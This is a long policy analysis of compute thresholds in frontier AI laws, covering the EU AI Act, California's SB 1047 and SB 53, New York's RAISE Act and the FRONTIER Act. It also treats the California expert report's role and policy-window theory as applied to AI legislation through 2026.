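Negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules in talks from 6 to 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. The law would presume that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carry systemic risk, and their developers would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

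It is less clear who first suggested 10^25. According to CSIS, the American order, published less than six weeks before the deal, served as a benchmark for the European negotiators. The Commission explained that the lower European threshold covered the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

That narrow reach probably helped the threshold survive, because governments protecting their own start-ups could accept a rule that covered two American companies. Each side could also expect to correct the threshold later. The Commission can change it, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A company above it can argue that its model is an exception.

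### Seven versions of the threshold

| Measure | Training compute | Money test | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Over 10^26 | None | Report training plans, security and test results to government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; duties since August 2025 |
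| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| S.B. 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Basic release reports and incident reports; above the money test, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Published safety protocol, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
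| HB 286 (Utah) | At least 10^26 | Yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Died March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Over 10^26 | Two tiers of revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties | Release and incident reports; then a safety framework and yearly audit; then a licensed verifier | In committee |

SB 1047 also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

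The money tests changed more than the compute figure did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that RAISE originally required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, as SB 1047 had. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. This moved the money test from the model to the company, so the later laws use the compute figure to identify frontier developers and the revenue test to identify those that can afford the required paperwork.

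A developer that meets only the compute test has few duties under S.B. 53. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required even less of such a developer, since only large developers would have had to produce the plans and incident reports.

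The FRONTIER Act's first financial tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The second requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure.

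### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of these thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then researchers at GovAI. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and greater capability brings more opportunity for serious harm. Compute is also a single quantity that developers can calculate before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous skills only once a model exists. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent, for instance against a cloud provider's records. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a specific exemption.

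Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then to use evaluations to determine which precautions those models need. SB 53 is fairly close to this, because crossing its compute threshold leads mainly to disclosure requirements. SB 1047 imposed more requirements on models above the threshold, including the ability to shut a model down.

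Nothing special happens at 10^26, as critics often point out. LawAI answers that most characteristics governments regulate are continuous, and that legislators in other fields set lines anyway. Speed limits are one example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

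### How well compute tracks danger

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training can produce a stronger model from less compute.

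One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B on standard tests. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. They came out only seven months apart. The example shows that compute is a poor way to rank models built with different methods. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, since neither model came near 10^25 FLOP.

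Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods cut that requirement threefold each year. Two years later, it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. If the requirement fell sixfold each year instead, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Reason Foundation's figure, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, would leave the requirement at about 3.5 × 10^25 after two years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a doubling about every eight months (plausibly five to 14), or close to threefold a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year.

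Applying any of these rates to every developer is probably a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements and found that the biggest gains depend on scale, and that progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. This is mildly reassuring about a laboratory with a tiny budget, but a company training with 10^25 operations is already working at large scale.

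Thresholds based on training compute also leave out *inference compute*, the computation a model uses to answer a request. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its results improved when it had longer to work. A model given a thousand attempts at breaking into a system may succeed where a single attempt would fail, but its training compute and legal status are the same in both cases. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training-compute thresholds would lose much of their value if progress came increasingly from inference.

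Later evidence partly supports him. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the training that follows the first run. A regulator who used compute to rank the two models by capability would have got the order wrong. The dip may have been temporary, since Epoch expected compute to rise again with later models.

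Despite these findings, the 10^26 threshold still identifies frontier companies reasonably well, because those companies keep buying more computing power. But it becomes less reliable every year as a line below which models are safe. The legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

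### Who can move the line

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it, including some far from the frontier, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". As methods improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Both problems may occur at once, and raising the threshold to fix the first would worsen the second.

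Legislators have given officials different powers to update what these laws cover. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An early version of S.B. 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists removing that power among the changes made to address opposition. The Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on.

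The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the threshold. But if a new method made catastrophic capabilities available at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

Hooker prefers a threshold that changes as the field does, for example one set relative to other models released in the same period, combined with other measures of risk. Such a threshold would stay useful longer, but a developer planning a large training run could not be sure of its legal position until it knew what its competitors had done. S.B. 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify that it is. Reviewing a fixed threshold every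 year is a clumsy compromise between a fixed threshold and a moving one, and it depends on legislators acting on the review's findings.

### Regulating the company instead

Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes choosing the companies by characteristics such as their total spending on AI research and development.

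They argue that many of the risks arise from the company as a whole. An employee may steal research secrets that apply to every model, or a company may use a system internally for months before releasing it. Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by supervising a large bank as a whole and also checking its individual products. A test based on the company would also spare developers and officials from working out how much compute to attribute to each new version of a constantly retrained model.

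The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives this argument some support. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved a model the company had not released. Lieu's bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers only systems offered to third parties. Instead of a compute figure, it uses training costs above $100 million and revenue from the system of at least $500 million. These tests still apply to individual systems, so the bill could miss the kind of event that prompted it.

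The obvious weakness of a company test is that it can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. CSIS discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reported to have cost about $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, is meant to reach such cases by covering models that cost over $5 million if their developer has also spent over $100 million on models in the past year.

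The choice of company characteristic matters just as much. A laboratory with no revenue might spend $3 billion over three years and train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A test based on spending alone would cover it. S.B. 53 would require only the basic reports from it, because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would also place it in the lowest tier, because the next tier requires revenue as well as spending. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but a company can build a very capable model before it sells anything.

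Recent laws already combine the two approaches. Utah's child protection plan is the clearest case. A company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations and had enough revenue would have been responsible for its popular chatbots, even those running on smaller models. The most important duties in the FRONTIER Act also depend on the company's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the bill on the grounds that it ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", as quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office. His reasoning is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, but the bill still requires a model above 10^26 operations before any duty applies.

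Keeping both tests is reasonable for now. The compute threshold exempts rich companies that do not train frontier models, and the spending test spares small companies that do from heavy duties. But a developer below the compute threshold is exempt entirely, however much it spends, so combining the tests does not address Hooker's main concern.

### Why the threshold spread

Unlike licensing, which is itself a duty, a compute threshold can be combined with any duty, from confidential reports to shutdown controls. Supporters of strict and light regulation can therefore back the same threshold while disagreeing about the rest of the law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal used a threshold in their 2025 testing bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

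The definition was also easy to copy. S.B. 53, HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act define a foundation model in nearly identical words. The model must have learned from broad data, its developer must have designed it to produce general output, and people must be able to adapt it to many different tasks. A legislator who borrows that text does not have to defend a new definition to technical experts, and companies prefer to apply one definition in every state. CSIS adds that many of the same researchers, companies and advocacy groups worked on several of these laws, so the compute threshold spread through them as well as through copied text.

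Having few opponents probably also helped the threshold spread. It exempts almost every company in the country, so small firms have little reason to fight it. Licensing could use the same threshold, and Altman's 2023 proposal was limited to efforts above a certain scale, but its opponents objected to the licence itself. Comparing the two is therefore a little unfair to licensing, because a threshold imposes no burden until a legislature attaches a duty to it.

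The spread of 10^26 is weak evidence that the campaigns behind these bills were winning, since SB 1047 and HB 286 both contained the number and failed. It also doesn't show that legislators had examined the figure and found it right, because most of them took it from an earlier text.

Copying may also make the figure harder to change. S.B. 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If every jurisdiction checks the others' thresholds before changing its own, a number chosen in 2023 could remain in force after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. The department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's version takes effect.

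## California's two frontier AI bills and the expert report between them

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both frontier AI safety bills that reached California's governor. Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Between the two, a panel he had asked for advice published a report on frontier AI policy. The report's stated purpose was to inform the state's choice without backing a bill, which is close to the role of an honest broker.

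### What SB 1047 would have required

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its *author*, and an outside group that helps to write and promote it is a *sponsor*. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

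The bill's compute and cost thresholds limited it to the largest models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which describes this earlier bill, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

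An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

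Wiener softened the bill before it reached Newsom. In August 2024 legislators dropped criminal penalties for false statements in safety filings and gave up a planned regulatory division, leaving only the board. They changed the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care", and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

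OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would discourage developers from sharing their models openly, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill would not cover equally risky models that small companies could build.

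The bill passed the Assembly by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Its supporters included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and over 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The three groups also claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, but did not give the poll question.

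### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data.

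Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant evidence of what the systems could do and how fast they were improving.

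Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill in his message both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law could cover dangerous small models and exempt harmless uses of large ones. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's comments earlier, while there was still time to amend the bill.

### The panel and its method

Newsom asked three people to lead the report: Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing and data science; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 less than two months earlier, so the bill's supporters had reason to wonder whether the panel would be fair.

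The review process gave the panel some protection. Twenty-four outside experts reviewed a draft, including Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047. Others were Markus Anderljung, Arvind Narayanan and Gillian Hadfield, who had taken quite different positions on licensing and private regulators. The panel published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses from the public. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses.

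Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report with the three leads, drew on the International AI Safety Report for the science and on the history of other industries for policy lessons, rather than running their own experiments. One of their cases is the 1988 Morris worm, a program that compromised 5–10% of internet-connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned for years about weak security on the early internet, but by the time commercial users arrived, the flaws were hard to remove. Another is the tobacco industry, which publicly stressed doubt about the harms of smoking even though its own research had confirmed them.

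Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety policies and test results, and so behave better than tobacco companies did. The final version accepts that the motives may differ. The comparison still supports the narrower point that a company may have financial reasons to withhold evidence of its product's risks.

The panel also defined "evidence" more broadly than critics of AI regulation sometimes do. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence could have justified waiting indefinitely, but his own panel told him that a state could reasonably act before the harm appeared.

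### What the panel recommended

The report's principle is "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on what they disclose, but outsiders should be able to check it.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about how they obtain training data, protect their models, test them and manage their risks. They cited a 2024 transparency index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about safety measures and 15% for openness about a model's effects after release. They thought companies could disclose much more at little cost, since they already produce most of this information for internal use.

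The California Report on Frontier AI Policy calls third-party assessment "essential" because outside evaluators are more numerous, more varied and more independent than a developer's own staff. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so the report favours a legal safe harbour (protection from lawsuits and account bans) for people who test models in the public interest. It does not include a schedule for compulsory audits.

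For *incident reporting*, they suggested making reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones. On *whistleblowers*, they noted that an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be reporting a crime. The state might therefore protect reports about a wider range of conduct, and would also have to decide whether to protect contractors.

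The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the law's purpose. Like Heim and Koessler, it recommended using training compute only as a first filter. It also warned against generic measures of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

The report states that it does not argue for or against any particular legislation, and it keeps to that insofar as it never recommends passing or rejecting a named bill. But it covers only some of the policy options. Its principles "form a package", and most of that package consists of ways to produce and check information. The report does not compare the package with licensing or a power to block releases. Both Newsom, who wanted a path to some law, and opponents of strict rules could accept this narrower range more easily than SB 1047's supporters could.

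### How SB 53 took shape

SB 53 was still a much smaller bill when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. It protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both provisions came from SB 1047, where they had attracted little opposition. In July, about three weeks after the final report appeared, Wiener added requirements for safety plans, incident reports and a yearly outside audit. The audits would have started in 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*, which shows the bill's successive versions.

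In September, the legislature removed the audit from the bill, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. GovBuddy's *SB 53* contains the final text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California report (June 2025) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Do not rely on compute alone; avoid generic company-size tests | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
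| **Safety plan** | Required before training, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Developers should disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| **Release of a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | Allowed; large developers publish a summary of the risks they assessed |
| **Shutdown ability** | Required | No recommendation | Dropped |
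| **Outside assessment** | Independent audits | "Essential", with legal protection for researchers | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| **Incident reports** | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; the public may report too |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Consider covering more than illegal conduct | Protects employees who handle safety risks, but not contractors |
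| **Cloud companies** | Must check customers who may train a covered model | No recommendation | Dropped |
| **Who updates the coverage** | State board, by regulation | Make both the numbers and the measures easy to change | Department of Technology advises; only the legislature can act |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | No figure | $1 million per violation |
| **CalCompute** | Planned | Outside its scope | Planned |

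SB 53 kept most of the 2024 bill's provisions for informing the state and the public about risks, but dropped the rules that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. It also kept the requirement that a large developer comply with its own published plan, so an employee who reports a release that breaks the plan is reporting a violation of the law. This closes the gap in whistleblower protection that the panel had described.

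The incident rules are weaker than the table suggests. Theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident under that heading only if it results in death or injury. The September amendments narrowed several categories in this way, which excludes many of the near misses that regulators in other fields learn from.

### How each side used the report

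The legislature's opening findings in SB 53 repeat some of the report's principles almost word for word, but with omissions. The panel had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key instruments for increasing transparency. The corresponding finding in the law leaves out third-party evaluations. Another finding repeats the panel's claim that transparency can improve accountability, competition and trust, but omits the phrase "trust-but-verify".

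Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both quoted the report. Anthropic claimed in a letter to the legislature that the bill put the report's "trust but verify" approach into practice through disclosure. By then the bill no longer required an audit, so verification would depend mostly on whistleblowers, incident reports and penalties for false statements. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and CCIA quoted the panel's warning against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, and asked for the law to cover risky models from small developers too.

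The trade groups had a point, since the panel had cautioned against measures like SB 53's revenue test. But in the parts of the letter that the committee printed, the groups did not ask for the third-party assessment that the panel had considered essential.

Advocates on each side selectively quoted the report's recommendations to support their case, though any legislator could check a quotation against the full text.

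### Who changed sides

Newsom made the most important switch when he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, and the reasons he gave in 2024 do not fully explain it. SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test, so its main duties apply to fewer developers than SB 1047's might have. It also does not exempt harmless uses. If he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it overlooked small models and ignored how people use AI models, he should have objected to SB 53 too. He may have found these flaws tolerable in a law that mostly requires documents.

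Anthropic moved from qualified approval to open support. In its 2025 letter, it criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", a harsher judgment than it had given in 2024, and explained that SB 53 would legally require practices it already followed. The Chamber of Commerce moved from urging a veto to opposing the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee listed OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents, although large technology companies often leave such positions to their trade associations.

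The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* again lists Economic Security California Action and Encode as sponsors, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Li, who had opposed SB 1047, joined Chayes and Cuéllar in praising SB 53 when Newsom signed it. They said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). They spoke openly and after the vote, so this was not stealth advocacy. But a governor benefits politically when he can present a law alongside praise from his own expert panel, and future panels may find it harder to persuade critics that they have no stake in what follows.

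### Whether the report opened the way

One explanation is that the campaign for SB 1047 could go no further, and the report gave Newsom and Wiener another way to proceed. The timing fits, because Wiener expanded SB 53 soon after the report came out. The Assembly committee described the bill as an attempt to implement the panel's recommendations. The report also gave Newsom new evidence of risk. Between the draft and final versions, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Newsom could therefore sign a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse his veto.

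The idea of disclosure predated the panel. SB 1047 would have made developers' safety records available to the public in redacted form. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had similar disclosure duties, in June 2025 without a governor's panel. This weakens the claim that legislators needed the report to think of such a law. It is weaker evidence about whether a governor who had just vetoed one such bill would have accepted another without the report.

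### Whether the failed bill produced the report

The evidence that SB 1047 led to the report is stronger. Newsom turned to the three leads the same month he vetoed the bill, and his veto message acknowledged that it had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI. He agreed that the state needed safety rules but had just rejected a bill that both chambers had passed, so he had good reason to show he was working on an alternative.

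Newsom might have commissioned a report even without vetoing SB 1047. In September 2023, a year before the veto, he had ordered state agencies to study the risks of generative AI. But a report prompted only by that order probably would not have concentrated on frontier models or devoted a section to what had changed since SB 1047.

The failed bill may also have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate, a contrast that Anthropic's letter drew. If it did, Wiener's campaign for the stricter rule achieved something that would not show up in a count of enacted bills. But the contrast could also have hurt him by making audits look like a leftover from the bill Newsom had rejected.

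### Whether bargaining explains the result

Neither of these explanations accounts for the changes legislators made in September 2025, when they removed the audit, lowered the penalty and excluded contractors from whistleblower protection. The report had been final since June, so nothing new in it could have prompted the changes. The committee wrote that they were meant "to address opposition concerns", and the trade groups thanked Wiener in their letter for some of them, including less detailed safety plans. Almost all the changes narrowed the bill, and dropping the audit went against the panel's emphasis on independent checks.

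Even after the concessions, the trade groups still wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and they objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The concessions also did not restore the unanimous support of May. In the final Senate vote, 29 members supported the bill and eight opposed it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

Wiener may also have been bargaining mainly with Newsom. At the signing, he thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", help he said he had lacked in 2024. Because Newsom might issue another veto, he had more power over the text than any trade group. The public record does not show how far Newsom's requests overlapped with those of the trade groups.

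Wiener made the largest cuts even earlier, when he wrote the new bill and before anyone could bargain over its text. He left out the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the checks on cloud customers, probably because he expected Newsom to object to them. Bargaining with companies therefore explains the last stage well, but it explains the whole difference between the two bills only if pressure from companies also caused the veto.

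### The records that would settle it

Drafts of SB 53 from before 17 June 2025 would help test the report's influence. If Wiener's staff had already written in requirements for safety plans and incident reports, the report mainly gave political cover to a bill that was coming anyway. Staff could have taken those ideas from the report's March draft, so drafts of the bill from before that would be the most useful.

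Letters and meeting notes from July to September 2025 would show who asked for each cut. If the governor's staff sought to remove the audit requirement before the trade groups did, Newsom's preferences mattered more than the committee's wording suggests. If a request appeared first in a company's letter and then in similar terms in the amended bill, that would instead suggest the company had influenced the change.

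The most important record is Newsom's file on SB 1047, including staff advice and notes of his meetings with companies in September 2024. It could show whether he had decided on a veto before hearing from the companies, and whether he already wanted a disclosure law when he chose the panel.

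## Policy windows, from ChatGPT to the incidents of 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 when few officials in Washington wanted to discuss AI safety. A year later many members of Congress were demanding action on it, yet Congress passed no AI safety law before the November elections. Kingdon's concept of a policy window offers one explanation for why attention only sometimes leads to a law.

### What opens and closes a window

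A policy window opens when either the problem stream or the politics stream changes. An accident can open one by making a problem urgent, and an election can by bringing in officials who want to act. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a law is about to expire and Congress has to renew it. A new proposal doesn't open a window on its own, since specialists produce proposals all the time.

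A window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when they try to deal with it but give up, or when the event that worried them drops out of the news. It also closes if the officials who cared leave office, or if nobody can offer a workable proposal in time.

*Coupling* means joining a proposal to a problem while politics allows it. Officials must accept that the problem is theirs to solve. The proposal must be complete enough to vote on and plausibly address the problem, so a finished bill about chatbots and children would be of little use after a cyberattack. The people who can block the bill, such as a committee chair or a president, must support it or at least let it through. A policy entrepreneur can make the connection but can't create all of these conditions alone.

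Each government has its own windows, so a closed one in Congress did not stop California and New York from legislating in 2025.

### Accidents and long periods of stability

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, looked more closely at the events that open windows. He defined a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The harm also falls on a particular place or group. Such an event gives people who already wanted change fresh evidence and new allies.

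Oil spills are one of his main examples. Congress had argued for about 15 years over a national oil spill liability law, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their stricter rules.

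Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy in most fields barely moves for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology. Policy stays stable while a small group of officials and interest groups controls a subject and most people accept that group's description of it. It changes when the accepted description shifts and opponents take the subject to other committees, courts or governments.

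American nuclear power followed this course. In the 1950s, a small circle of officials, scientists and companies ran it with little opposition. Critics gradually persuaded the public that it was dangerous and challenged it in courts and state agencies. After 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

These accounts lead to different predictions about what follows an AI accident. Birkland's work suggests that attention will rise and legislators will propose bills aimed at the kind of harm that has just occurred. Kingdon would expect a short opening in which nothing passes while powerful officials object. He would also expect any law that does pass to build on an older draft. Baumgartner and Jones would expect most accidents to change little while the same committees stay in charge, but would expect large changes that continue for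 years once control shifts.

### 2023: attention came before proposals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, the month Altman testified to the Senate. President Biden signed his executive order in October. Congress held hearings but passed no law on frontier AI.

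Proposals were slow to arrive. Hawley and Blumenthal released a one-page licensing framework in September 2023. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI accountability bill that November, a year after ChatGPT's release. The bill passed committee but never became law.

This fits Kingdon's account, because officials accepted the problem before anyone had a finished solution. The president could act by order without Congress, but his successor revoked the order in January 2025. Even if a bill had been ready, it might well have failed, because Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate.

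### 2025: preparing for a later opening

Political interest in AI safety then fell. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but when the series reached Paris in early 2025, it was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone set out three ways advocates could respond. They could try to raise interest with better arguments. They could also look for policies that reduced AI risks and helped with goals governments already had, such as preparing for cyberattacks on essential services. She insisted that the second benefit be genuine, which rules out the disguise that Pielke calls stealth advocacy. Finally, advocates could draft rules that had no chance of adoption yet and keep them ready in case an AI incident revived interest.

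Supporters of federal preemption also looked for an opening. After the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium, they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

When an incident came, the bill that was furthest along owed more to the preemption campaign than to anyone following Whittlestone's advice. According to LawAI, Representative Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, and eventually persuaded Representative Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos and its hacking abilities had moved her to support the bill. Obernolte already had a solution, and concern about catastrophic risk gave her a reason to negotiate over it.

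### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June 2026, though it is dated 2 June. Much of its content was older. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft reused text from several bipartisan bills, including one to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis. Obernolte had announced his own plan for the centre in January, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

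The 269-page draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

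Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also quotes the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, who said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." So a detailed proposal existed by June, but the specialists and allies it needed had not accepted it.

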